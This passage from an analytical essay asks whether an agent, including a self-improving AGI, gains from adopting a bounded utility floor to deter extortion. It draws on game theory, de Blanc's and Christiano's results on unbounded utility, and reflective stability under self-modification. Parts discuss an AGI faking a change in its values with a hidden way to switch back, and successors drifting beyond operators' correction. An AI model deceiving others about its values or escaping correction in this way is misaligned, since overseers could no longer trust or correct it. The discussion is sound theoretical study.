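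The theorem does not cover the choice between paying and refusing, because it applies only to games in which players choose from a continuous range and do not end up at its edge. A floor can still work similarly, because the threatener can vary its demand continuously. If the target adopts a floor at a loss of 990, just above the possible loss of 1,000, it still buys insurance and acts differently only when someone threatens it, but the most it will pay falls from 500 to 495. The target can raise the floor to a loss of just over 200 without losing anything as measured by U, and its payments keep falling as it does so.

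The theorem also shows only that some amount of a bias helps, and for some biases that amount is negative. For example, if a little altruism helps a player in some game, a little spite will usually hurt that player. The theorem doesn't support a floor of any particular depth.

Heifetz and colleagues, who focus mainly on evolution, show that if players with higher true payoffs become more common, the population does not settle on players who maximize their true payoffs. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, finds in a related model that if agents can also commit to an act regardless of what they believe about the other player, changed preferences are no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy. So a target of extortion that can commit in this way may not need to change its values.

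### Hiring someone with different incentives

Someone who cannot change their own values may be able to hire a person with different ones. John Vickers analysed this in 1985 for firms whose owners delegate decisions to managers. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), two competing owners pay their managers based on a mix of profits and sales, and the managers learn each other's contracts before competing. Although the owners care only about profits, they almost never tell their managers to maximize profits.

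Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 3 to make, and the market price is 12 minus total output. If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 3 units and earns 9. Suppose instead that one owner has her manager maximize a weighted sum of profit and sales, with a weight of 0.25 on profit and 0.75 on sales. Her manager acts as if a unit cost 0.75 and makes 4.5 units. The rival sees the contract and cuts back to 2.25 units, so her profit rises to about 10.1. But if both owners choose their weights strategically, each puts a weight of 0.4 on profit, and each firm makes 3.6 units and earns only 6.48.

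The best distortion also depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms choose prices for differentiated products instead of quantities, owners pay their managers to keep sales low, because a high price encourages the rival to raise its price too.

Delegation could remove the main drawback of a floor. Suppose the target keeps U and buys insurance itself, but hires a negotiator with a floor of 20 to answer all threats. The negotiator would pay no more than 10, so a threatener that knew this would make no threat, and the target would lose only the 2 it spends on insurance. This works only if the target cannot overrule or dismiss the negotiator once a threat arrives, because otherwise the threatener will deal with the target directly. The target must also decide in advance which demands the negotiator handles, which again requires it to define blackmail.

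The threatener can use the same methods. It might hire someone who enjoys carrying out threats, or adopt that taste itself. If it became certain to follow through, the target would need a floor of 10 instead of 20. As with the two owners, each side's distortion makes the other's less useful.

### When the threatener cannot see the floor

If players know nothing about each other's preferences, distorted preferences give no advantage. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that maximizing one's true payoff is then evolutionarily stable, one of several such results that Heifetz and colleagues cite. Dekel and his coauthors also found that when players can see each other's preferences, a population of true-payoff maximizers is not stable if it settles on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other symmetric outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

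These results concern players drawn from a single population, but a threatener and its target have different roles. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the analysis to several populations. It covers players who see their opponents' preferences, players who know only how common each type is, and cases in between.

Suppose a threatener knows only that a share f of targets have a floor of 20 and the rest have none. If it demands almost 500, only the targets without a floor pay, so its average profit is 500(1 − f) − 10, and threats remain profitable until 98% of targets have the floor. One target can hardly affect that share, so a hidden floor costs it 8 in uninsured risk and brings it nothing, and each target would prefer the others to have the floors.

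If the floors are just over 200 instead, the threatener can demand 100 from everyone or almost 500 from those without a floor. The larger demand is more profitable until 80% of targets have a floor. Beyond that point the threatener demands only 100, even from targets without a floor.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also considered players who only sometimes learn each other's preferences. According to Pardo's *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017), they found that a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences can make a strict Nash equilibrium unstable, even if it is very rare. (In a strict Nash equilibrium, each player would do worse by changing its strategy alone.) Pardo showed that if the signal is instead almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable no matter how often players receive it.

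Reliable information also matters more than frequent information in the running example. Suppose the threatener discovers a floor of 20 with probability q and otherwise assumes that there is no floor. The target's expected loss is 10 + 500t(1 − q), which is lower than with no floor if 500tq is more than 8. The threatener therefore has to discover the floor more than 8% of the time if t is 20%, and more than 32% of the time if t is 5%. But announcing the floor every day would achieve nothing, since a target with no floor could make the same announcement.

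### Checking, doubting and faking

The threatener needs to know how much a loss of 1,000 matters to the target compared with the sum it would demand, but it does not need to see the target's whole utility function. It must also know that V will determine the response, because an owner or ally who still counts losses in full might pay on the target's behalf. It must learn this before committing itself to the threat, because the target will refuse whether or not the threatener knows.

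Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could show others its code, or rewrite the code to make its goals easier to read. AGIs that wanted to keep the rest of their code private could let a program examine it and reveal only their utility functions. This is easiest if the agent has an explicit utility function to show. Omohundro points out that designers may leave a system's first goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, although he expects the system to make them explicit as it improves itself.

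An agent's behaviour also reveals its values. In the example, a target that buys insurance for 2 shows that it has no floor of 200 or less. But declining insurance does not prove that a target has one. A target that kept U could decline it to appear to have a floor, at an expected cost of 8, which is the same as the cost of a real floor of 20. The two targets behave alike until someone threatens them. Then the one with the floor refuses to pay and the other pays.

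Faking the change would be the best option if it always worked. A target that kept U while everyone believed it had a floor of 20 would face no threats and could buy its insurance secretly, so it would lose only 2. Miller and colleagues recognize this and expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also expect others to worry that even a real change may not last, because the agent may have hidden a way to switch back.

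A threatener that needs few resources to make a threat should give little weight to weak evidence that the floor is real. Suppose a threat uses resources worth 10, and the threatener thinks there is a probability r that the floor is real. Demanding almost 500 then brings it about 500(1 − r) − 10 on average, so the threat is worth making unless r is at least 98%. If the threat used resources worth 150, a probability of 70% would be enough to deter it. Deterring threats that take few resources therefore requires both a shallower floor and better proof of it.

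An imperfect inspection can still provide that proof if it makes faking a bad choice. Suppose t is 20% and threateners believe any target that passes inspection. A target with a real floor of 20 loses 10. A target that fakes one loses 2 if it passes, but 102 if the inspection exposes it, because it then also has to pay threateners. If the inspection exposes more than 8% of fakes, a target loses more on average by faking a floor than by having a real one, so a target that works this out will not fake. The threatener can then trust the result, provided it is sure that targets work this out. A target with more to lose from accidents would lose more by having a real floor, and might fake one instead.

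Reliable inspection also affects targets that have no floor. Miller and colleagues describe a defender who cannot lie and whose castle may be strong or weak. A defender with a strong castle will say that it is strong, so others can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Similarly, if targets with floors could easily prove they had them, threateners would assume that any target refusing inspection had no floor.

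Threateners could then also choose their victims. A threatener with the resources for only one threat would pick the target with the deepest floor, so each target would want a slightly shallower floor than the others. Miller and colleagues expect this kind of competition to have extreme results. If many AGIs had the same technology, could not coordinate and would die if they were slightly less competitive than their neighbours, they would abandon almost all their original values for ones that influenced other agents. In the example, floors would rise until they were just over 200, since a target loses nothing by raising its floor that far. Going further would mean giving up insurance worth 8 to avoid paying 100, so a target would do this only if it thought it had more than an 8% chance of being chosen.

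## Can an agent with unbounded values evaluate the change at all?

The comparisons so far have all produced finite expected losses, because the running example contains only one threat and one accident. A real agent must also allow for dangers it has never met, and it may not know how large they could be. If its utility function U is unbounded, its expected utility may not exist, in which case it cannot use its original values to judge a floor.

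### A gamble with no finite value

Suppose a hazard works like the St Petersburg game but destroys units instead of paying prizes. It destroys 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite.

Suppose the target thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that such a hazard exists. Each possibility then adds only a millionth of a unit, but there are infinitely many of them, so the expected loss is still infinite. The target preferred a floor just over 200 to no floor because 2 + 100t is less than 2 + 500t. Adding an infinite loss makes both sides infinite, so the target no longer prefers the floor. If the target also assigns some probability to a matching gamble with gains, its expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

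The target could try to ignore whatever is the same under both options. The hazard exists whether or not it adopts the floor, so the only difference is the 400t it saves in payments. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, mentions a similar rule that adds up the differences between two options instead of each option separately, and that comes from the theory of economic growth. The rule helps only if the target's choice has no effect on the hazard.

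### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, showed that the problem is not confined to specially built gambles. In his model, an agent acts, its environment responds with a perception, and this repeats forever. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. Some computable function also sets a positive lower limit on each of these probabilities. For example, the environment that program number i simulates might have a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ.
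- The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives.
- The utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can confirm. For any number, the program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility (or, for losses, at most that much).

Every unbounded computable function of perceptions meets the last condition. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity or undefined. If it has neither limit, as with the target's U, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

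The proof depends on how large a number a short computer program can print. A ten-character program can print 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, a number with ten billion zeros. If each extra binary digit in a program halves its probability, a program of that length still has a probability of about one in 10²⁴. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. De Blanc proves that for every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many values of n.

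For each of these programs, he constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then gives it at least as much utility as the number the program prints. The probabilities of these environments can shrink only at a computable rate, so B(n) exceeds their reciprocals infinitely often. The sum for expected utility therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and cannot converge. More evidence does not help, because at every stage there are such environments that fit all of it.

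The same construction applies if the target counts only the differences between its options, as long as the environment can respond to its choice. In some simulable environments, an unknown power destroys a vast number of units if the target adopts a floor, and in others it does so if the target doesn't. Both kinds have positive probability, and the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. So the differences don't add up to a finite number either, and the target can't rank adopting a floor against keeping U.

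De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could care about the world instead of its perceptions. The theorem would then not apply, though a similar one might. He considers the assumption that the agent cares about its perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's friends and family instead of about them. The agent could also have an uncomputable utility function, or rule out some computable environments. He suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest approach, because expected utility then always exists. In the earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) concluded that, for a computable utility function and this kind of prior, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

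Even when expected utilities exist, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper therefore also requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on utility.

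A floor alone does not solve de Blanc's problem. Armstrong's V has a floor but no ceiling, because he wanted the friendly AI to keep pursuing unlimited gains. Under de Blanc's assumptions, an agent with V would rate every policy as infinitely good, so it would still have no basis for choosing among them.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging exploits this sensitivity to remote possibilities. In Yudkowsky's 2007 version, a stranger threatens to simulate and torture a vast number of people unless he gets the victim's wallet.

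In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recounts it, a mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has them and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal therefore expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he does not dispute the arithmetic.

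The version with a threat is the extreme case of making up for low credibility with a larger threat, and even a very deep floor is enough to stop it. Suppose the target thinks there is a one in 10¹⁶ chance that a mugger can and will do what he threatens, and suppose making the threat takes 0.01 units' worth of the mugger's time. By the earlier formula, a floor deters the threat if its depth is at most c/p, which is 0.01/10⁻¹⁶, or 10¹⁴. A target that stops counting losses beyond 100 trillion units will give this mugger at most 0.01 units, and the floor will almost never change its other choices.

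*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that an agent can escape the threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. But Bostrom's mugger makes Pascal a promise, which looks like that kind of trade, so the commitment doesn't protect him. A floor on his values wouldn't either, but a ceiling would.

An unbounded agent has to take remote possibilities into account even without a mugger, who only draws attention to one of them. One reader of the essay observed that the next rock Pascal sees might be an all-powerful alien with demands of its own, and that if you are vulnerable to the mugger, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory." This is an everyday version of de Blanc's problem.

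### A lottery that is better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, showed that an agent with unbounded values cannot escape the trouble with infinite sums just by ranking options in some other way. His argument does not assume that the agent calculates expected utilities, or even has a utility function.

He assumes that the agent has preferences over all probability distributions, and that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. Suppose they are worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on. Replace each prize with a fair coin toss between 0 and the next prize up. The agent prefers each replacement, since a 1/2 chance of 1 is better than 0, a 1/2 chance of 3 is better than 1, and so on.

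But the new lottery is identical to the old one. It still gives a 1/2 chance of 0, because the coin tosses send half of every prize's probability there. The chance of 1 is half of the old 1/2 chance of 0, which is 1/4, and the other chances work out the same way. So the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

Christiano's argument depends on dominance, the principle that improving every part of a mixture improves the whole. This is hard to deny for a mixture of two parts, but Christiano applies it to infinitely many. An agent can avoid the conclusion by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable, but then it won't care if someone doubles the chance of every good outcome.

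If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of −3, a 1/8 chance of 9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on. Pairing the 1 with the −3, the 9 with the −27, and so on makes every pair worse than 0 on average. Leaving the 1 on its own and pairing the −3 with the 9, the −27 with the 81, and so on makes every part better than 0 on average. By dominance, the lottery is then both better and worse than 0.

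Christiano thinks the easiest escape is to give up unbounded utilities, although he admits that they describe what someone prefers, and argument may not be able to change that. For anyone committed to them, he suggests giving up preferences over lotteries, and perhaps also giving up probability as a way of describing uncertainty. A target who did this would have to judge the floor without any of the calculations in the previous sections.

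### Savage's axioms

In 1954 the decision theorist Leonard Savage set out axioms that let him derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from only its preferences among acts. He defined an act as any assignment of consequences to possible states of the world. Wakker reports that Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen.

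Two games show why. Game A is the St Petersburg game with its prizes paid in units of utility. Game B is the same, except it pays 3 instead of 2 for a head on the first toss. Either game is better than any single prize. For example, a prize of 1,024 is worse than a version of A that pays nothing if the first head comes after toss 2,000, because that version has an expected utility of 2,000.

Savage's axiom P7 implies that if one act is at least as good as every consequence of another, it is at least as good as the other act. A is better than every prize B might pay, so A is at least as good as B. By the same reasoning B is at least as good as A, so the agent must be indifferent. But B never pays less than A and pays more half the time, so the axioms also require the agent to prefer B. The contradiction disappears only if utility is bounded, which rules out such games.

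Wakker blames completeness, the requirement that the agent can rank every pair of acts. He notes that other researchers mainly blamed P7 and P6, an axiom that lets the agent divide the possible states into pieces small enough not to affect its preferences. When he relaxes only completeness, the other axioms allow unbounded utility and still cover familiar cases such as the normal distribution. Toulet (1986), in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, also weakens completeness. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gives axioms that allow unbounded utility by covering only lotteries whose expected utility is finite.

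The target can keep U and still compare floors if its beliefs about threats and accidents give every option a finite expected loss. If they don't, giving up completeness removes the contradiction but leaves the target unable to rank the options.

The axioms themselves are open to dispute. *Utility need not be bounded* argues that someone who favours Savage's axioms because they imply boundedness needs a separate reason for wanting bounds, or the argument is circular. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that the axioms usually let an act tie with another that dominates it, although a common defence of expected utility is that it prevents such mistakes.

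### Binding later choices when nobody is making threats

An unbounded agent may have reason to restrict its future behaviour even if it never meets a threatener. In *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* (2022), MichaelStJules discusses an example of Christiano's in which an agent holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. It plays and wins, say, 1,024. Someone then offers to exchange the prize for a new ticket, for a fee of 500. The new ticket has infinite expected value, so the agent accepts. It would have accepted the offer whatever the prize, so it has in effect paid 500 to exchange one ticket for an identical one, and the same deal can be offered again after the next draw.

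Before playing, the agent would want to commit to keeping its first prize. MichaelStJules compares this to two standard problems in decision theory:

- In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Players who take only the closed box usually end up richer, but once the predictor has acted, taking both always brings $1,000 more.
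- In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can tell that the traveller will pay him later. After the rescue, the traveller would rather keep the money.

In each case, a rule that gives the best prospects in advance looks worse when the time comes to follow it. Many people do not think Newcomb's problem or the hitchhiker refutes the agent's values, so MichaelStJules suggests that the tickets may show only that choosing greedily at each step is a mistake. A theory of choice should not be rejected just because it requires agents to make commitments.

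He still prefers bounded utility functions. He calls commitments "messy, risky and ad hoc", and he isn't sure that they would solve the other problems with unbounded utility. Bounded utility, by contrast, comes with a formal proof that it works in idealized cases.

His preference is partly justified, since a separate rule for every kind of gamble would be hard to write. But the example supports a commitment more directly than a bound. If the agent plans to keep its prize, it has the same chances as if it plans to exchange, and it saves the fee. It can see this by comparing the two plans prize by prize, although both have infinite expected utility under U. A bound would also stop the exchanges, but it would change how the agent judges many other gambles, and the agent cannot use U to determine whether that is worthwhile.

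How much the agent needs either protection depends on how often it meets such offers, and nobody with finite wealth can offer a real St Petersburg ticket. *Closest stable alternative preferences* argues more generally that agents whose preferences let others drain their resources are under pressure to change, and that this pressure is strong for an agent that makes trillions of related decisions and absent for one that makes only one.

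In a related objection to MichaelStJules's use of Savage, a reader pointed out that the axioms are very strong, since they require preferences over every mathematically possible assignment of consequences to states, including physically impossible ones. MichaelStJules agreed and withdrew his description of the axioms as "fairly weak". However, he argued that what we call physically impossible usually has a very low probability rather than zero, because we could be wrong about physics. He thinks ignoring such possibilities is basically acceptable, but he doubts that anyone can find a principled reason for it.

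### The case for keeping unbounded values

Someone who values each life as much as the last may see no reason to stop just because the mathematics is awkward. A reader quoted a comment to this effect under Christiano's post: "The utility function is not up for grabs." The theorems show that certain attractive principles are jointly inconsistent, and the agent can choose which one to give up. Giving up unbounded values also has a drawback, the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas described.

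*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds an objection to hard ceilings. An immortal agent that could count only 20 billion units of pleasure might live happily for a million years, reach the limit, and then starve because nothing it did would matter any more. A curved ceiling avoids this because further gains always add some value. The essay also raises the question of how a designer could set the limit for an agent whose abilities or responsibilities might grow.

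An alternative is to change the agent's beliefs. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people someone claims to have power over, the less likely we should consider the claim. Very few people can ever be in a position to prevent harm to 20 quadrillion others, so the target of such a threat might divide the probability it assigns to the threat by about 20 quadrillion. The mugger then gains nothing by threatening more people.

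Such a penalty can also make expected utility finite. Suppose the target divides the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of units at stake. The expected loss from each hypothesis then equals its ordinary probability, and these losses add up to at most 1. This does not contradict de Blanc's theorem, because no computable function can set a lower limit on the reduced probabilities.

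The penalty may make the agent too sceptical. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that a successful response to global warming could affect billions or trillions of future people, so the agent would initially put the chance that humanity could do anything about it at one in billions or trillions. If the universe is infinite, everyone might be able to affect any number of people, and the penalty would lose its justification. Christiano also argued that if one decision could affect a vast number of people, a vast number of people could instead be making correlated ordinary decisions, so that everyone's choices have enormous stakes.

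Ignoring every probability below some cut-off is simpler but easier to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of someone who treats probabilities of 1/20 or less as zero. A friend offers him a game with a twenty-sided die in which he wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and loses a fortune on 20. He sees no risk and keeps playing until he is ruined.

Several readers of Christiano's post thought that unbounded utility was acceptable if extreme outcomes were unlikely enough. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about the number of happy people in the universe already give an infinite expectation. They disagree about what a reasonable person should believe, and neither his theorems nor Savage's can settle that.

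### How deep a bound each problem requires

Bounds of any size make expected utilities finite. The target could put a floor and a ceiling 10¹⁰⁰ units from 0, or physics may already bound U. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that the part of the universe we can affect may have only finitely many possible states, which would give U a highest and a lowest value.

But a limit that far away still lets remote possibilities dominate. A hypothesis with a probability of one in 10³⁰ could contribute an expected loss of 10⁷⁰, far more than the 2 units for insurance or the 500 for a threat. Christiano is less worried about this case, because he thinks an agent with very large but bounded utilities could reasonably keep its options open and try to find out what is going on, which would lead to fairly normal behaviour. But the earlier tables decide the matter only if the bound is shallow enough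 that remote hypotheses contribute very little. If the remote hypotheses that depend on the target's choice have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁶, limits 10¹⁴ units from 0 keep their contribution to about 0.02.

These bounds don't protect against an ordinary extortionist. The threatener in the running example could still get up to 500 from a target with a floor at 10¹⁴. The target's reason to consider a floor just over 200, or even one of 20, comes from extortion, and it applies only if threateners can see the floor. The reasons for a very deep bound apply even if no one can see it.

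An agent with unbounded values could therefore make its preferences consistent by adopting a very low floor and a very high ceiling. It could then use the resulting bounded function to decide whether a higher floor would reduce extortion by enough to be worth the insurance it would give up. It could not justify the first bounds by expected utility under U, since that calculation fails. It would have to accept them because it found Christiano's dominance principle or Savage's axioms more convincing than its own lack of limits.

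## Would a bounded agent keep its bound as it improves itself?

After the target replaces U with V, it judges every later change by V. An agent that can rewrite itself may do so thousands of times, and its floor deters threateners only as long as each new version keeps it.

### Why an agent would keep V

The usual argument that the floor would last has four steps:

1. The agent compares possible successors by how much V it expects each of them to bring about.
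2. Consider two successors with the same abilities, knowledge and resources. One maximizes V and the other maximizes some other function, W.
3. In any situation, the first successor takes the option with the highest expected V. The second sometimes takes a different option, whose expected V is at best equal.
4. The first successor therefore brings about at least as much V on average, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the second.

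Suppose the target has a floor of 20 and nobody is threatening it. A successor with the same floor doesn't buy insurance, and its expected loss under V is 1% of 20, or 0.2. A successor devoted to U buys the insurance for 2. The second successor is worse by 1.8 under V, so the target builds the first.

The argument does not use the floor. With U in place of V, the same steps show that an unbounded agent would stay unbounded, as in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. Yudkowsky calls such a property a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom", because an AI wants to keep the property if it has it and to stay without it if it doesn't. So whether an agent ends up bounded depends mostly on whether it started that way. Bounds do help in one respect, because without both a floor and a ceiling the expected utilities in the third step may not exist.

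The argument also assumes that other agents respond only to what the agent does. *Closest stable alternative preferences* calls the stability of expected utility maximizers "almost a theorem" and lists the exceptions, such as when other agents care about the agent's internal structure or put it under social pressure to become something else. The target adopted its floor because threateners look at its values, so it is one of these exceptions from the start.

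### A bounded agent is not a contented one

A bounded agent differs from a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a satisficer that values paperclips linearly and has a threshold of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. An agent that maximizes a bounded function of paperclips would keep counting them to make sure.

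*Mild optimization*, an article on AI alignment, makes the same point with an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it would use up all the matter it could reach if that made success slightly more likely. A bounded agent can therefore have as much reason as any other agent to keep improving itself.

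A satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, as Yudkowsky notes in *Reflective stability*, because it may accept a maximizer as its successor. Armstrong argues that it may even want one, because if reaching the threshold takes a complicated strategy, a self-improving satisficer may find it easier to turn itself into a maximizer than to work out the strategy itself.

One reader supplied a case in which a satisficer has to turn itself into a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5 on average, below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, since that is the only way to meet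 her threshold.

Another reader pointed out that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance and plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong agreed, and concluded that such satisficers would already behave like maximizers in many situations.

Whether the example applies to bounded values depends on whether the limit is on the expected number of paperclips or on the number counted in each outcome. A satisficer in effect maximizes min(E[paperclips], 9), where E stands for the expected number, while a bounded maximizer maximizes E[min(paperclips, 9)]. Offered a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, the satisficer accepts, because the expected number is 10. The bounded maximizer would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. If Sally were a bounded maximizer, she would value 9 and 10 paperclips equally, so rewriting herself would leave her expected value unchanged at 8.5.

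One of Armstrong's critics compared a limit outside the utility function to a law that binds a man who wants only money and can exempt himself from it. A target that keeps U and resolves to stop caring at some point would still have a reason to remove the limit. A target that wants a lasting floor should therefore build it into V.

### Ties and cheap upgrades

Sally would neither gain nor lose by becoming a paperclip maximizer. The stability argument shows that an agent never prefers a successor without V, but it doesn't rule out indifference.

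A hard floor creates many such ties. Suppose the target has a floor of −20 and has lost 1,000 units that it can never regain. Every outcome it can still reach is worth −20. Under V, a successor that looks after the remaining units is worth the same as one that burns them, and a successor with a floor is worth the same as one without. The same happens to an agent that has reached a hard ceiling and is certain to stay there.

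The target might also be tempted to change its values in advance so that it would return to U after losing more than 20 units. By U, the change would be useful, because the target would then protect whatever it had left after a disaster. By V, the target would be indifferent if it expected no threateners, because the change affects only what it does when V is flat. If it expected threateners to read its values, it would reject the change. A threatener could destroy 20 units and then threaten the other 980, for which the target would pay up to 490, and those first 20 units count in full under V.

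An agent can settle ties by keeping its present design unless a change is strictly better. It would also keep this rule, because dropping it would not be strictly better. The rule helps less when losing the floor comes with an improvement. The successors in the stability argument are equally able, but the best new design available might be faster and also lack the floor.

If nobody makes threats, a target with a floor of 20 would accept such a design for a gain in speed worth more than 1.8 units. If a threat comes 20% of the time, the gain would have to exceed 6.75. Measured by U, the floor is then worth 92, the difference between an expected loss of 102 without it and 10 with it. The target gives up the floor for so little because V counts being extorted as a loss of at most 20, however much the threatener takes. So the shallower the floor, the less the agent cares about the extortion that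 would follow from losing it.

### Small differences and small mistakes

A curved floor avoids exact ties, but the differences that remain may be too small to matter. Suppose the target values a loss of L units at −20(1 − e^(−L/20)), which approaches −20 without reaching it. The difference between losing 200 units and losing 1,000 is less than 0.001. If inspecting a successor's code takes 0.01 units of effort, the target has no reason to check whether the successor can tell these losses apart.

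A tiny error could remove the bound altogether. A successor might have the same curved floor but also subtract a billionth of a unit for every unit lost. For losses of up to 1,000,000 units, its values would differ from V by at most 0.001. But it would count a threat to destroy 10¹⁵ units as a loss of a million, which would outweigh any ordinary payment even if the threatener followed through after only one in a thousand refusals. By V, the mistake lowers expected value by at most 20 times the chance of ever meeting such a threat, so the target has little reason to look for it. Once the mistake is made, the new agent's values are unbounded and it has no wish to correct them.

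Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied how severe such mistakes can be. "Bounded" here refers to an agent's abilities rather than its values. They use Everitt and colleagues' model but drop the assumption that the agent always finds the best option. Their agent may fall short of the best expected future utility by up to ε, and it discounts future utility by a factor γ at each step.

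They prove that if the agent can modify itself, the utility it stands to lose from step t onwards can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the most it could have gained, 1/(1 − γ). A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the first step. The agent may therefore accept a change that does great damage later, because the damage, discounted to the first step, is smaller than ε.

For example, if γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the agent can gain at most 100. Its loss can be about 1.5 at step 500 and the full 100 by step 918. An agent that couldn't modify itself would never lose more than 0.01 with the same ε.

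Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor. An agent with slightly wrong values protects them as carefully as it would have protected the right ones. A target that set its floor at 210 instead of the intended 201 would keep it at 210, but one that chooses its successors carelessly might end up with no floor.

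These are worst cases, and the model leaves out operators who could correct the agent. It also assumes that modifications don't affect the agent's beliefs or utility. The growth comes from discounting, so it matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent's discount factor implies. Tětek and colleagues also show that, as long as the agent still falls short of optimal by at most ε, it never loses more than ε by going back to its first policy and may gain much more. An agent worried about drift could therefore keep its original design to return to.

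Outside correction may also become less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues that edits that raise an agent's utility can conflict with its ability to learn. If the edits keep enlarging the range of hypotheses the agent can represent, a finite amount of correction may no longer generalize to new situations. Designers who noticed that the agent had lost its floor might then find it hard to teach it to have one again.

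### One floor or one per copy

An agent that improves itself may also copy itself, and a floor can apply either to the copies' combined loss or to each copy's loss. Suppose the target divides its 1,000 units equally among 50 copies, and a threatener threatens all of them at once for the usual cost of 10.

If each copy has a floor of 20 on its own losses, it counts its own 20 units in full and pays up to 10. The threatener can then collect 500 from all the copies together, as much as from a target with no floor. If each copy instead has a floor of 20 on the total loss, it counts the destruction of all 1,000 units as a loss of 20, and the copies will pay at most 10 between them, so only this second kind of floor deters the threat.

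By the stability argument, an agent whose V depends on the total would build copies that also care about the total. If its V refers to "my losses", a copy might take this to mean only the copy's own losses. An agent that added up the bounded values of all its copies would have no bound, because it could always make more copies. With a ceiling of 200 for each copy, ten copies could be worth 2,000.

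This ambiguity also affects AI systems, because a developer can run many instances of one model. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that modest payments would keep them from rebelling. It notes that instances might care about each other's money as much as their own or not at all, and recommends paying every instance, which works in both cases. A target facing threats has no such easy remedy, because the floor that protects it depends on which case is true of its copies.

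### Threats make the floor shallower

Threateners who read the target's values can give it a reason to change V, just as they gave it a reason to change U. A target with a floor just over 200 still pays up to 100 to a threatener. It can avoid this by moving to a floor of 20, and whether the move is worthwhile now depends on V.

By U, the drawback of a floor of 20 was that the target lost insurance worth 8 more than its price. But V counts the accident as a loss of only about 200, so going without insurance has an expected loss of about 2, the same as the premium. By V, the move therefore has almost no drawback, and the target makes it even if threats are rare. The table shows the expected losses when the chance of a threat is 1%.

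| Change | Judged by | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor to a floor of 20 | U | 7 | 10 | No |
| No floor to a floor just over 200 | U | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Floor just over 200 to a floor of 20 | V with a floor just over 200 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

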